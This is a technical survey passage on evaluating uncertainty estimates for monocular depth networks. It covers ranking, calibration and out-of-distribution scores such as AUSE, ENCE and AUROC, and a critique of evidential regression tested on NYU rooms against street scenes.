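Hornauer and colleagues report times for methods applied to an already trained network, using Monodepth2 on KITTI. The depth prediction alone took 5.9 milliseconds, the flip difference took 11.8, and the gradient score took 18.8 with one layer or 27.4 with several. Eight dropout samples plus the original prediction took 53 milliseconds.

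### Choosing a method

If the network can be retrained, a Gaussian head is a sensible default. It adds almost no computation, and Landgraf and colleagues judged it the most promising of their five methods. On its own, it is a weak choice when unfamiliar images are the main concern, because nothing in its training makes the variance rise on them. An ensemble whose members each predict a variance covers both kinds of uncertainty, and a sub-ensemble can replace it when memory or time is short. If there is time to run the network only once per image, evidential regression offers an epistemic estimate, but λ needs tuning and the estimate needs checking on unfamiliar images before anyone relies on it. For a network trained on video without measured depths, self-teaching is preferable to a likelihood based on image mismatch.

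If the network cannot be retrained, the choice of method depends on what the user has access to. Flipping only requires running the network twice, so it works even if the supplier gives no access to the network's internals. The gradient score needs access to the decoder's features. A second network needs a few thousand images with measured depths from the place where the system will operate, and comparison across views needs a moving camera. Turning on dropout is risky in a network that wasn't trained for it. When Hornauer and colleagues tried this on MonoViT, a transformer-based depth network, trained on stereo pairs, the resulting uncertainties ranked pixels worse than a random order would.

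The choice of method also depends on the intended use. Discarding the worst pixels of an image requires only a ranking, which a gradient score or a learned confidence can provide. A robot that must keep a safe distance from a wall needs an uncertainty in metres. Gaussian heads, ensembles and evidential networks trained on metric depth provide one, although it can still be too small. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (2026) found that every uncertainty estimate it tested on KITTI had the wrong overall size, and corrected this by multiplying each estimate by a single constant, without retraining.

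## How an uncertainty map is scored

A good uncertainty map has higher values where the depth errors are larger. Its values also match the size of those errors, and they rise on images unlike the training data. Researchers score these properties separately, and a map can do well on one score and badly on another. Four pixels are enough to show how most of the scores work.

| Pixel | Error (metres) | Stated uncertainty (metres) | Error divided by uncertainty |
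|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

### Ranking pixels by error

The usual test of how well an uncertainty map ranks pixels by error is to discard pixels, most uncertain first, and track the mean error of those that remain. A plot of this error against the share of pixels removed is called a sparsification curve. If the ranking is good, the curve falls quickly.

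The mean error of the four pixels is 0.4 metres. Removing D, the most uncertain pixel, lowers it to 0.2. Removing B next leaves it at 0.2, because B's error equals that mean, and then removing C lowers it to 0.1. A perfect ranking, called the oracle, would remove C before B and give 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The two curves differ by 0.05 metres at one of the four steps.

The area between the curves is the area under the sparsification error curve, or AUSE. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* by Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gives a formal definition:

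AUSE = ∫₀¹ [E_U(α) − E_O(α)] / E dα

Here E is the mean error of all pixels, E_U(α) is the mean error after removing the fraction α of pixels with the highest uncertainty, and E_O(α) is the mean error after removing the fraction α with the largest errors. For the four pixels, the average difference between the curves is 0.0125 metres, and dividing by 0.4 gives an AUSE of 0.03, compared with 0 for a perfect ranking.

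Subtracting the oracle makes comparisons between networks fairer, because even with a perfect ranking, removing pixels cuts the mean error less when the error is spread evenly than when most of it comes from a few pixels.

A second score, the area under the random gain (AURG), compares the curve with random removal. Removing pixels at random leaves the mean error at 0.4 metres on average, so the gains at the four steps are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.175 metres. The oracle's mean gain is 0.1875 metres. For a fixed depth map, AUSE and AURG add up to the oracle's gain if they are in the same units, so they rank uncertainty maps identically. AURG is still useful because a negative value means the map ranks pixels worse than chance.

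### From optical flow to depth

AUSE comes from optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames. Researchers in that field already used sparsification plots, and Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018) introduced the step of subtracting the oracle curve in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*. They used the score on frames from Sintel to compare ensembles with networks that predict their own variance.

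A single network with a variance output had an AUSE of 0.133. Ensembles of eight networks without a variance output scored between 0.191 and 0.212 and took about eight times as long to run. Ensembles whose members also predicted variances scored 0.127 at best, only slightly better than the single network. Ilg and colleagues suggest that the members learned to discount the same difficult pixels and so became more alike. Their own network, which predicts several possible motions and merges them, scored 0.095.

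They computed the curve for each image, scaled it to start at 1, and averaged the curves. This gives every image the same weight, but they point out that it can also give a very large error in one image the same weight as a very small error in another. The alternative is to rank all the pixels in the dataset together. Their best network scored best with both methods, although with the pooled ranking it did slightly worse than other ensembles at the highest uncertainties.

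The choice matters more on unfamiliar images. Uncertainty maps could rank the pixels within each image perfectly, and so get a perfect per-image AUSE, even if their average uncertainty were the same for a good depth map as for a useless one.

Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found some cases of this kind in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*. They tested seven networks that reconstruct a scene from several images. Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank of each pixel's uncertainty with the rank of its error. Across 168 combinations of network, dataset and output, the median correlation within images was 0.43. Seven combinations met their minimum of 0.10 within images but fell below it when they pooled the pixels across images.

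### The comparison by Poggi and colleagues

Poggi and colleagues brought AUSE to self-supervised depth estimation and introduced AURG. They trained versions of Monodepth2 on KITTI with video, stereo pairs or both, and compared up to 11 ways of estimating uncertainty. For each test image, they removed 2% of the pixels at a time and drew separate curves for absolute relative error (AbsRel), root mean square error (RMSE) and the share of pixels whose predicted depth was off by more than a factor of 1.25.

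The table gives AUSE for AbsRel, with AURG in brackets. These values are in units of the error measure, without the division by E in the formula above.

| Method | Trained on video | Trained on stereo pairs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip difference | 0.044 (0.012) | 0.036 (0.020) | 0.036 (0.018) |
| Dropout | 0.065 (0.000) | 0.103 (−0.029) | 0.103 (−0.027) |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.058 (0.001) | 0.028 (0.029) | 0.028 (0.030) |
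| Snapshot ensemble | 0.059 (−0.001) | 0.028 (0.029) | 0.029 (0.028) |
| Likelihood based on image mismatch | 0.039 (0.020) | 0.022 (0.036) | 0.028 (0.029) |
| Self-teaching | 0.030 (0.026) | 0.022 (0.035) | 0.022 (0.033) |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with self-teaching | 0.029 (0.028) | 0.023 (0.035) | 0.023 (0.033) |

The best method depended on the training data. With video, where the camera motion also has to be estimated, self-teaching clearly beat the image-mismatch likelihood. With stereo pairs, where the camera positions are known, the two methods did equally well on AbsRel, but the likelihood method was well ahead on RMSE, with an AUSE of 0.94 against 1.68.

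Ensembles without a variance output ranked pixels well when trained on stereo pairs, but no better than chance when trained on video. Poggi and colleagues attribute the difference to the unknown scale of depth in video training. With video, adding a bootstrapped ensemble to self-teaching improved AUSE by only 0.001 and required eight times as many networks at test time.

A method's score also depends on the error measure. With video training, dropout had no gain over random removal for AbsRel, but for RMSE it gained 0.94 metres, more than double the flip difference's gain. This could happen if the dropout variance mostly followed distance, because errors in metres are largest at long range. The bootstrapped ensemble's RMSE gain was −0.74 metres, so discarding its most uncertain pixels was worse than discarding pixels at random.

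All these results come from one network design, trained and tested on the same dataset. They are good evidence about ranking on familiar streets, but a different method could do best on unfamiliar images.

### What AUSE leaves out

Halving every uncertainty in the four-pixel example doesn't change the order in which pixels are removed, so both curves stay the same and AUSE is still 0.03. But the mean ratio of error to uncertainty doubles from 1.29 to 2.58, and a robot that kept a safety margin of twice the stated uncertainty would now keep half the distance from every wall.

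Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, therefore call AUSE a relative measure and report calibration alongside it. They compared ensembles with dropout on depth completion, where a network uses an image to help fill in a sparse lidar scan. They trained on synthetic street scenes, tested on real ones, and found ensembles consistently more reliable.

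A correct uncertainty estimate can still have an AUSE above 0. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues generated data with known noise and scored the true distribution. Its AUSE was 0.23 when the noise varied from point to point and 0.59 when it was the same everywhere. The scores were above 0 because the correct standard deviation describes only how large errors tend to be, and an individual error may be small by chance. AUSE also has no upper limit, so a value of 0.3 is hard to judge without a comparison on the same data.

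Poor predictions can also have a low AUSE. In another of their tests, each input had two equally likely answers, just as a pixel on the edge of a chair could belong to the chair or to the wall behind it. An ensemble predicted the midpoint and had an AUSE of 0.007, against 0.518 for the true distribution. The midpoint was almost always wrong, but the ensemble's variance closely matched the size of the error. A network that places points in the empty space between chair and wall could get a nearly perfect score in the same way.

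Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against replacing AUSE with Spearman's correlation, which was near zero in all their tests. That result is odd because the tests included data with widely varying noise, scored with the true distribution, where the correlation should be clearly positive. The problem may be in their computation rather than in the measure.

### Whether the uncertainty is the right size

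The most direct way to check the size of a stated uncertainty is to divide the absolute error by it. There are several ways to average this ratio, and they can give different results. If the uncertainty is a prediction of the absolute error, the mean ratio should be 1, and a mean of 2 indicates that the uncertainty is half what it should be. If the uncertainty is the standard deviation of a Gaussian, the mean ratio should be 0.80, because most errors are smaller than one standard deviation.

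*Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* uses two versions that both equal 1 for a correct Gaussian:

- r_med is the median of error divided by uncertainty, divided by 0.6745
- r_rms is the root mean square error divided by the square root of the mean variance

For the four pixels, r_med is 1.85 and r_rms is 1.71, compared with a simple mean of 1.29. The median version is less sensitive to a few extreme errors. The root-mean-square version is more relevant to a system that assumes Gaussian errors. Ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

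**Intervals and calibration curves.** An uncertainty also implies intervals that should contain the true depth a certain share of the time. For a Gaussian with predicted depth d and standard deviation σ, the 90% interval is d ± 1.645σ. Three of the four pixels have a true depth inside this interval, so coverage is 75% instead of 90%. Halving the uncertainties leaves only one pixel's true depth inside its interval, and coverage drops to 25%.

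Repeating this for every level from 0% to 100% gives a calibration curve, which plots the share of true depths inside the interval against the share that should be there. A calibrated network's curve follows the diagonal. One summary is the area between the curve and the diagonal. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues use a weighted sum of the squared gaps between the two, computed from one-sided limits rather than intervals, and found it the most stable and interpretable of the four scores they tested.

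An uncertainty estimate can have a perfect calibration curve and still be useless. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The true values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For each one, the network outputs a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with a width drawn at random. The width is unrelated to the error, yet the calibration curve is exactly the diagonal because, averaged over the whole dataset, the distributions that are too wide compensate for those that are too narrow.

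The same cancellation can occur between scenes. Deng and colleagues fitted a correction that brought coverage to the promised level over whole datasets, but coverage was still more than five percentage points off on two thirds of the held-out scenes. They computed error bars for their size ratios by resampling whole scenes rather than pixels, since pixels from one scene are not independent.

**Negative log-likelihood**, the loss that trains a Gaussian head, can also serve as a test score. Its mean over the four pixels is −0.49, and halving the uncertainties raises it to 1.70. The score needs no bins or thresholds, and its expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution matches the true one.

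Negative log-likelihood is hard to interpret. The best achievable value depends on the noise in the data, which is usually unknown. A network can also improve its score by predicting depth more accurately, even if its uncertainty matches its errors no better than before. And a few confident mistakes can dominate the result. In one experiment, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues left a gap in the training data and tested across it. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 36.4, against −1.6 for the true distribution, while its calibration error was only 0.0145. The large value is a useful warning, but it does not show how many predictions were bad.

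**Binned calibration error.** Levi and colleagues proposed comparing errors and uncertainties among pixels with similar uncertainty. They sort the predictions by σ and divide them into N bins of equal size. In each bin they compute the RMSE and the square root of the mean variance (RMV). The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, is

ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

ENCE is the average distance of the size ratio r_rms from 1 across the bins. If the four-pixel example is split into two bins, A and C are in the lower bin and B and D are in the upper one. Their ratios are 1.41 and 1.75, so ENCE is 0.58. Halving the uncertainties raises ENCE to 2.16.

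ENCE penalizes uncertainties that are too small more than those that are too large. An uncertainty at half its proper size adds 1 to the sum, while one at twice its proper size adds 0.5. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse measurements, notes that ENCE is also sensitive to outliers. A network that gives every pixel the same uncertainty can score a perfect 0 if that number matches its overall error. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the uncertainties vary, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean.

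### How an average hides errors at near or far range

Suppose half the measured pixels are near the camera, with an RMSE of 0.3 metres and a stated uncertainty of 0.1 metres. The other half are far away, with an RMSE of 1 metre and a stated uncertainty of 1.04 metres. The stated uncertainty is three times too small for the near pixels, which show the objects a robot is most likely to hit, but r_rms over all the pixels is 1.00. Squared errors are so much larger at long range that a 4% overestimate there cancels the shortfall nearby.

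Binning by uncertainty exposes the problem here because the near and far pixels fall in different bins, with ratios of 3 and 0.96. If the network's uncertainty were 0.74 metres for every pixel, the ratio would be 1 in every bin and ENCE would be 0, even though the uncertainty would be more than twice as large as it should be for near pixels and about a quarter too small for far ones. Finding this error requires binning the pixels by true depth, which gives ratios of 0.41 and 1.35.

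*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) uses "consistency" to mean calibration across levels of uncertainty and "adaptivity" to mean calibration across properties of the input. Such properties include distance, brightness, surface type and camera, and each needs its own bins.

*Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* applies both tests to depth, with 20 bins each. For the bins by depth, it first multiplies all the uncertainties by the constant that gives the lowest score, so the score measures only the miscalibration that no single constant can remove. For the network MonoProb, the error was more than three times the stated uncertainty in the nearest range, compared with nearly twice over all pixels.

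*MonoProb* (2023) introduced two scores, ARU and RMSU, to measure the absolute quality of an uncertainty. Both measure how far the predicted uncertainty is from the actual absolute error at each pixel, so they give better scores to uncertainties that are too small. If errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, half of the absolute errors are below 0.67 metres. A network that always predicts an uncertainty of 0.67 metres is therefore closer to the actual errors on average than one that correctly predicts 1 metre. When *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* rescaled MonoProb's uncertainty to roughly the right size, ARU worsened from 0.067 to 0.088.

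### Separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones

Ranking and size scores need measured depths, and researchers often compute them only on images from the same source as the training data. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* that such tests address only aleatoric uncertainty. They propose testing whether uncertainty estimates can separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, which requires no depth measurements. One of their test sets combines 654 indoor images from NYU Depth v2 with 300 outdoor photographs of places such as cliffs and harbours.

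The test needs one number per image, so the pixel values have to be combined. The usual choice is the mean:

image score = (1/P) Σ uₚ

where P is the number of pixels and uₚ is the uncertainty at pixel p. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis use the same average for their own method, which is not a depth uncertainty. They train a second decoder to reconstruct the photograph from the depth network's features and take the reconstruction error at each pixel as u.

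AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution image. Suppose three in-distribution indoor images have mean uncertainties of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, and two out-of-distribution street images have 0.4 and 0.6. The street image has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

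FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the system would accept if the threshold were set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. If 60 of the 300 outdoor photographs fell below that threshold, FPR95 would be 20%.

AUROC and FPR95 can differ sharply. If 10% of the indoor images have higher uncertainties than any street image, and the other 90% have lower uncertainties than any street image, AUROC is 0.90, which looks good. But the threshold has to sit above every street image to accept 95% of the indoor images, so FPR95 is 100%. FPR95 is more informative for a system that must not reject many ordinary images.

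Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis also report the area under the precision-recall curve, once with each group as the target. Random guessing gives an area equal to the target group's share of the images, which is 31% for the 300 outdoor photographs and 69% for the indoor ones, so the same score can be good for one target group and poor for the other.

Averaging over the image discards information about where the uncertainty is. If an unfamiliar object covers 2% of the pixels and raises their uncertainty from 0.2 to 2 metres, the mean rises only from 0.2 to 0.236 metres. Ordinary differences between rooms could easily change the mean by more than that. Using a high percentile of the per-pixel uncertainty, or the average over the most uncertain region, would make the object easier to detect, but mirrors and object edges in familiar images would also raise the score more.

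Uncertainty in metres tends to grow with predicted depth, so a set of deep scenes may have a higher mean uncertainty than a set of shallow ones, even if both are equally familiar. Dividing each uncertainty by the predicted depth reduces this effect. One control is to compute AUROC from the mean predicted depth alone. If that separates the two sets just as well, the uncertainty map has not improved the separation.

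AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted depth was wrong. Low uncertainty on an unfamiliar image lowers the network's AUROC, even if the network predicts depth accurately there and low uncertainty is appropriate. Both AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the images rank by uncertainty, so halving every uncertainty changes neither.

### Accuracy and certainty scores

Some depth papers use three scores that Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, designed for labelling the objects in an image. Each small patch of the image counts as accurate or inaccurate, and as certain or uncertain, depending on two thresholds. The scores are:

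- p(accurate | certain), the share of certain patches that are accurate
- p(uncertain | inaccurate), the share of inaccurate patches that are uncertain
- PAvPU, short for patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty, the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain

Mukhoti and Gal suggest setting the uncertainty threshold to the average uncertainty over a validation set, or trying a range of thresholds. Landgraf and colleagues, who applied the scores to Depth Anything V2, count a depth as accurate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. They count a pixel as certain if its uncertainty is below the median for its image, so half the pixels are uncertain however good the depth map is.

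Suppose 96% of the pixels are accurate. The best possible uncertainty map places all the inaccurate pixels in the uncertain half, which gives a PAvPU of 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54. A random map scores 0.50, and the worst possible map scores 0.46. In general, if a fraction a of the pixels is accurate and a is above one half, the maximum score is 1.5 − a, so a more accurate network has a lower maximum.

The random map also scores 0.96 on p(accurate | certain), because 96% of all pixels are accurate. A perfect map scores 1, so the useful range is 0.04 wide. Only p(uncertain | inaccurate) has a wide range, from 0.5 for a random map to 1 for a perfect one.

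The table shows how this affects the comparison on NYU Depth v2 for the largest encoder. It adds the p(accurate | certain) that a random map would get, which equals the share of accurate pixels.

| Method | p(accurate given certain) | Same score for a random map | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian head | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.912 | 0.521 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.734 | 0.508 |
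| Two flips and the original | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.598 | 0.507 |
| Learned confidence | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.268 | 0.483 |

The Gaussian head is the best of these by a clear margin, most obviously on p(uncertain | inaccurate). The learned confidence ranks pixels worse than chance, although 0.946 looks strong. Either a poor map or a map with its sign reversed would produce this pattern. The sign could be reversed if high confidence were read as high uncertainty.

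The network's accuracy also causes scores to differ between datasets. Landgraf and colleagues describe p(accurate | certain) values of at least 0.963 on aerial images as near-perfect. On those images, the Gaussian head with the smallest encoder scored 0.976, slightly below the 0.979 that a random map would have scored.

*Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also criticises PAvPU for its dependence on accuracy and adds a second measure to compensate. Using each image's own median uncertainty as the threshold is also a problem for unfamiliar images, because half the pixels are labelled certain even when the whole depth map is wrong. A fixed threshold from a validation set avoids this, as does reporting AUSE and AURG, which need no threshold.

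### Which score answers which question

| Score | Question it answers | Best value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSE | Do uncertain pixels have larger errors? | 0 | Size of the uncertainty; differences between images if computed per image |
| AURG | Is the ranking better than random removal? | The oracle's gain, which depends on the depth map | Size of the uncertainty |
| Size ratio over all pixels | Is the uncertainty the right size on average? | 1 | Errors that cancel, such as near against far; ranking |
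| Interval coverage and calibration curve | Do intervals contain the truth as often as promised? | The diagonal | Errors that cancel between pixels or scenes; ranking |
| Negative log-likelihood | How well does the predicted distribution fit the measured depths? | Depends on the data | Whether depth or uncertainty caused a bad score |
| ENCE, binned by uncertainty | Is the size right for both confident and uncertain pixels? | 0 | Errors that depend on distance; a constant uncertainty can score 0 |
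| ENCE, binned by true depth | Is the size right for both near and far pixels? | 0 | Errors that cancel within a depth range |
| AUROC | Do unfamiliar images get higher uncertainty than familiar ones? | 1 | Size of the uncertainty; whether the depth was wrong; small unfamiliar objects |
| FPR95 | How many unfamiliar images pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones? | 0% | The same as AUROC, and performance at other thresholds |
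| p(accurate given certain), median threshold | Are the more certain half of the pixels accurate? | 1 | Little beyond depth accuracy when most pixels are accurate |
| p(uncertain given inaccurate), median threshold | Do inaccurate pixels fall in the more uncertain half? | 1 | Size of the uncertainty; differences between images |
| PAvPU, median threshold | Do accuracy and certainty agree? | 1.5 minus the share of accurate pixels | Size of the uncertainty; differences between images |

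## The standard test: train on indoor rooms, test on street scenes

Amini and colleagues trained several methods on indoor rooms and tested them on driving scenes from ApolloScape. Every method gave higher uncertainty on the driving scenes than on the rooms. Meinert and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same code and found that an ordinary network with no output for epistemic uncertainty could also pass the test.

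### The protocol

The depth network is a U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the image in five stages, its decoder enlarges it in five more, and direct connections between matching stages preserve fine detail.

1. Take more than 27,000 indoor pairs of colour and depth images from NYU Depth v2, fill the holes in the depth maps, and reduce the images to 160 by 128 pixels.
2. Replace each depth with a value proportional to its inverse, so that very distant surfaces have values near zero.
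3. Assign the scans at random to training, validation and test sets in the proportions 80:10:10, with no scan in more than one set.
4. Set up three methods: a network with dropout that switches off 10% of its feature channels at random, an ensemble of separately trained networks, and an evidential network with λ = 0.1. The dropout and ensemble networks output a single depth map each.
5. Train for 60,000 steps of 32 images with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00005. Keep the weights with the lowest RMSE on the validation set. Train every model three times from new random weights.
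6. Draw a calibration curve on the test rooms.
7. Compute the entropy of the prediction at each pixel of the test rooms and the ApolloScape images, average it over each image, and calculate the AUROC.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian it equals log σ plus a constant, so an image's score depends on the average of log σ over its pixels. The logarithm reduces the influence of a few very uncertain pixels. The score therefore works better for scenes that are unfamiliar throughout than for familiar scenes with one strange object.

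Using inverse depth also makes the scores give most weight to nearby surfaces, because a given error in inverse depth corresponds to an error in metres that grows with the square of the distance.

### What the original test found

The calibration error in the table summarises the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal, and 0 is best. The last two columns give results for ensembles of five networks and for dropout with five samples.

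| Method | Calibration error, rooms | AUROC, streets against rooms | Negative log-likelihood, rooms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.126 | 0.99 | −1.23 | 31 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.048 | 1.00 | −1.08 | 10 ms |
| Evidential regression | 0.033 | 0.99 | −1.13 | 3 ms |

Evidential regression had the best calibration on the indoor rooms, and dropout was clearly overconfident. Dropout ranked first on negative log-likelihood, but each value has a spread of 0.3 to 0.4, so the differences in that score mean little.

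The street test hardly distinguishes the methods. The best and worst AUROCs differ by only 0.01, and no new method could improve on the ensemble's score. The test can detect a method that fails badly, but not rank several that work. Amini and colleagues conclude only that evidential regression is on par with the other methods on street scenes.

High scores are not surprising, because street images contain sky, road surfaces and long distances that rooms don't. *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2023) reports a similar outcome for an evidential network that predicts quantiles, such as the value that the true depth should stay below 95% of the time. The network's entropy rose clearly on ApolloScape, but so did that of dropout and an ensemble, and the new method did no better than either.

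### Which variance the calibration curve tests

To draw the calibration curve, the original scripts treat σ as the standard deviation of a Gaussian and count how many measured depths fall below each predicted limit. Measured depths can differ from predictions because of noise and because of what the model has not learned, so σ should include both the aleatoric and the epistemic variance, but Amini and colleagues used only the epistemic part.

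With dropout and the ensemble, each network outputs only a depth map, so the spread between the maps is the only uncertainty available. Intervals based on that spread leave out the noise and are likely to be too narrow. The higher calibration errors of these two methods are therefore not evidence that they estimate epistemic uncertainty worse.

The evidential network does estimate noise, but the curve doesn't use that estimate. The example pixel from earlier has an aleatoric variance of 0.04 and an epistemic variance of 0.01. Its epistemic standard deviation is 0.1 metres, so a 90% interval based on that alone extends 0.16 metres to each side. If the network's full predictive distribution is correct, only about 60% of measured depths fall inside that interval. So even a correct epistemic variance should fail this calibration test wherever the depths are noisy or ambiguous.

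The evidential network passed, probably because the variance labelled epistemic contains most of the rooms' aleatoric uncertainty. The only other explanation is that the rooms have almost no aleatoric uncertainty, which is hard to believe because they are full of mirrors, windows and object edges.

### Why the likelihood does not fix the split

Meinert and colleagues traced the problem to the training loss. For a given γ and α, the Student-t distribution that the network fits to the measured depths depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. A change in β can therefore cancel any change in ν. In every row of the table, α is 3 and β(1 + ν)/ν is 0.1. The second row is the example pixel.

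| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Evidence penalty for an error of 0.5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.0455 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

All four rows give the same predictive distribution, so they give the same likelihood for any measured depth. No amount of depth data can distinguish between the rows, even though the epistemic variance differs by a factor of about 90 between the first and the last.

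Whenever the prediction is wrong, the evidence penalty is lower for a smaller ν, so the loss keeps falling as ν approaches 0 and β shrinks with it. In that limit, all of the variance counts as epistemic, whatever the data.

In practice, training stops before it gets there. To find out where it stops, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with added noise of standard deviation 3. The penalty lowers ν fastest where the errors are large, so it has most of its effect early in training. ν changes slowly once the errors have shrunk, so its final value mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. That speed is related to how much the network has left to learn, but it is not a variance in the usual sense. Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative differences in the epistemic estimate are meaningful.

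The aleatoric estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 although the true noise was 3 everywhere. The width of the whole predictive distribution, which the likelihood does determine, came out close to 3. In another experiment, the noise was ten times larger on one side of the data than on the other, and the epistemic estimate reflected some of that difference. A depth network could similarly assign high "epistemic" uncertainty to a noisy pixel in a familiar room.

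*EvidMTL* (2025) trained networks to predict depth and object labels on NYU Depth v2, then tested them on ScanNetV2, another collection of indoor scenes. In the scene it illustrates, the network with the standard evidence penalty had extremely low ν, which made its uncertainty high everywhere, so the uncertainty map didn't help find the errors.

### The depth experiment run again

Meinert and colleagues then reran the original depth experiment and changed only the formula for the uncertainty. They compared three quantities from the evidential network:

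- the published epistemic uncertainty, √(β/(ν(α − 1)))
- the width of the Student-t distribution, √(β(1 + ν)/(να)), which they recommend as the aleatoric uncertainty
- 1/√ν, which they recommend as a rough indicator of epistemic uncertainty

The published epistemic uncertainty and the width of the distribution gave nearly the same calibration curve and nearly the same reduction in error when the most uncertain pixels were discarded. The indicator proposed by the researchers who ran this comparison, 1/√ν, was less useful on both tests. What Amini and colleagues called epistemic uncertainty was therefore close to the network's total uncertainty, which explains why it was so well calibrated.

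From the formulas, the published epistemic uncertainty divided by the width is √(α/((α − 1)(1 + ν))). For the example pixel, with α = 3 and ν = 4, the ratio is 0.55, so the two would be easy to distinguish. They are equal when ν = 1/(α − 1). For α = 3, this means ν = 0.5, where two thirds of the total variance counts as epistemic.

Finally, Meinert and colleagues removed the evidential part. They trained an ordinary Gaussian network on the same rooms and used its predicted σ in place of the epistemic uncertainty. After 26,000 training steps, σ was well calibrated. After 45,000 steps it was less well calibrated but separated streets from rooms better. They suggest that σ becomes far too large where epistemic uncertainty is high, although they describe this as speculation for such a complex dataset. They show the separation in entropy plots and give no AUROC.

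This result is a problem for the test as well as for evidential regression. A Gaussian head is supposed to measure only aleatoric uncertainty. If it can separate rooms from streets, a high AUROC on this test does not show that a method measures epistemic uncertainty. Calibration and separation also moved in opposite directions as training continued, so a researcher can improve one score and worsen the other by choosing when to stop training.

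The result seems to contradict Kendall and Gal, whose predicted variance fell slightly on unfamiliar images. But their networks were trained on outdoor scenes and tested on rooms. Errors in metres are usually smaller at short range, so a network might predict a lower variance for a room because it looks close. That could explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different networks and losses.

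Meinert and colleagues advise practitioners to treat evidential regression as a heuristic and to validate its output carefully, but they concede that it can be very useful. If a system responds to high uncertainty by rejecting the prediction and calling in a human, the exact value matters little as long as bad inputs get higher uncertainty than good ones. A method that achieves this without training on unfamiliar images is valuable. This argument does not apply to systems that need an uncertainty in metres.

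### Whether evidential methods represent epistemic uncertainty at all

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for judging epistemic estimates. Suppose a researcher could collect many new training sets of the same size and train an ordinary network on each. The spread of the networks' predictions for one input would show how much the prediction depends on which data a network was trained on. Jürgens and colleagues call this spread the reference distribution and argue that an evidential network should reproduce it.

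Their analysis covers classification and counting as well as regression. For the Normal Inverse-Gamma distribution, they prove that many different outputs fit the data equally well, in line with the argument about ν and β. They also study penalties that pull the output towards a fixed, usually very uncertain, distribution. Such a penalty in effect sets a budget for the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points. The size of this budget depends on the researcher's choice of λ rather than on the data.

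A simulation with one input variable approximated the reference distribution by drawing 100 training sets. The evidential networks' intervals differed substantially from it, especially where there were no training data. Changing λ by orders of magnitude did not reduce this difference much.

The proof about the likelihood applies directly to the depth networks of Amini and colleagues. The proof about the budget is weaker evidence against them, because it shows only that a mismatch occurs for some λ and some input, and it does not cover a penalty that depends on the size of the error, as theirs does. The simulations used very small networks. Evidential methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well, probably because detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, as Jürgens and colleagues suggest.

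*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that training evidential networks also stalls where α is close to 1, which is where the stated uncertainty is very high. The network computes α as 1 + log(1 + eᵒ) from a raw output o, so the gradient of the loss with respect to o contains the factor 1 − e^−(α−1). This factor is 0.86 when α is 3 but only 0.01 when α is 1.01. A pixel with such high uncertainty therefore has almost no influence on α during training, even if its predicted depth is badly wrong. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar vanishing gradient where the evidence is zero.

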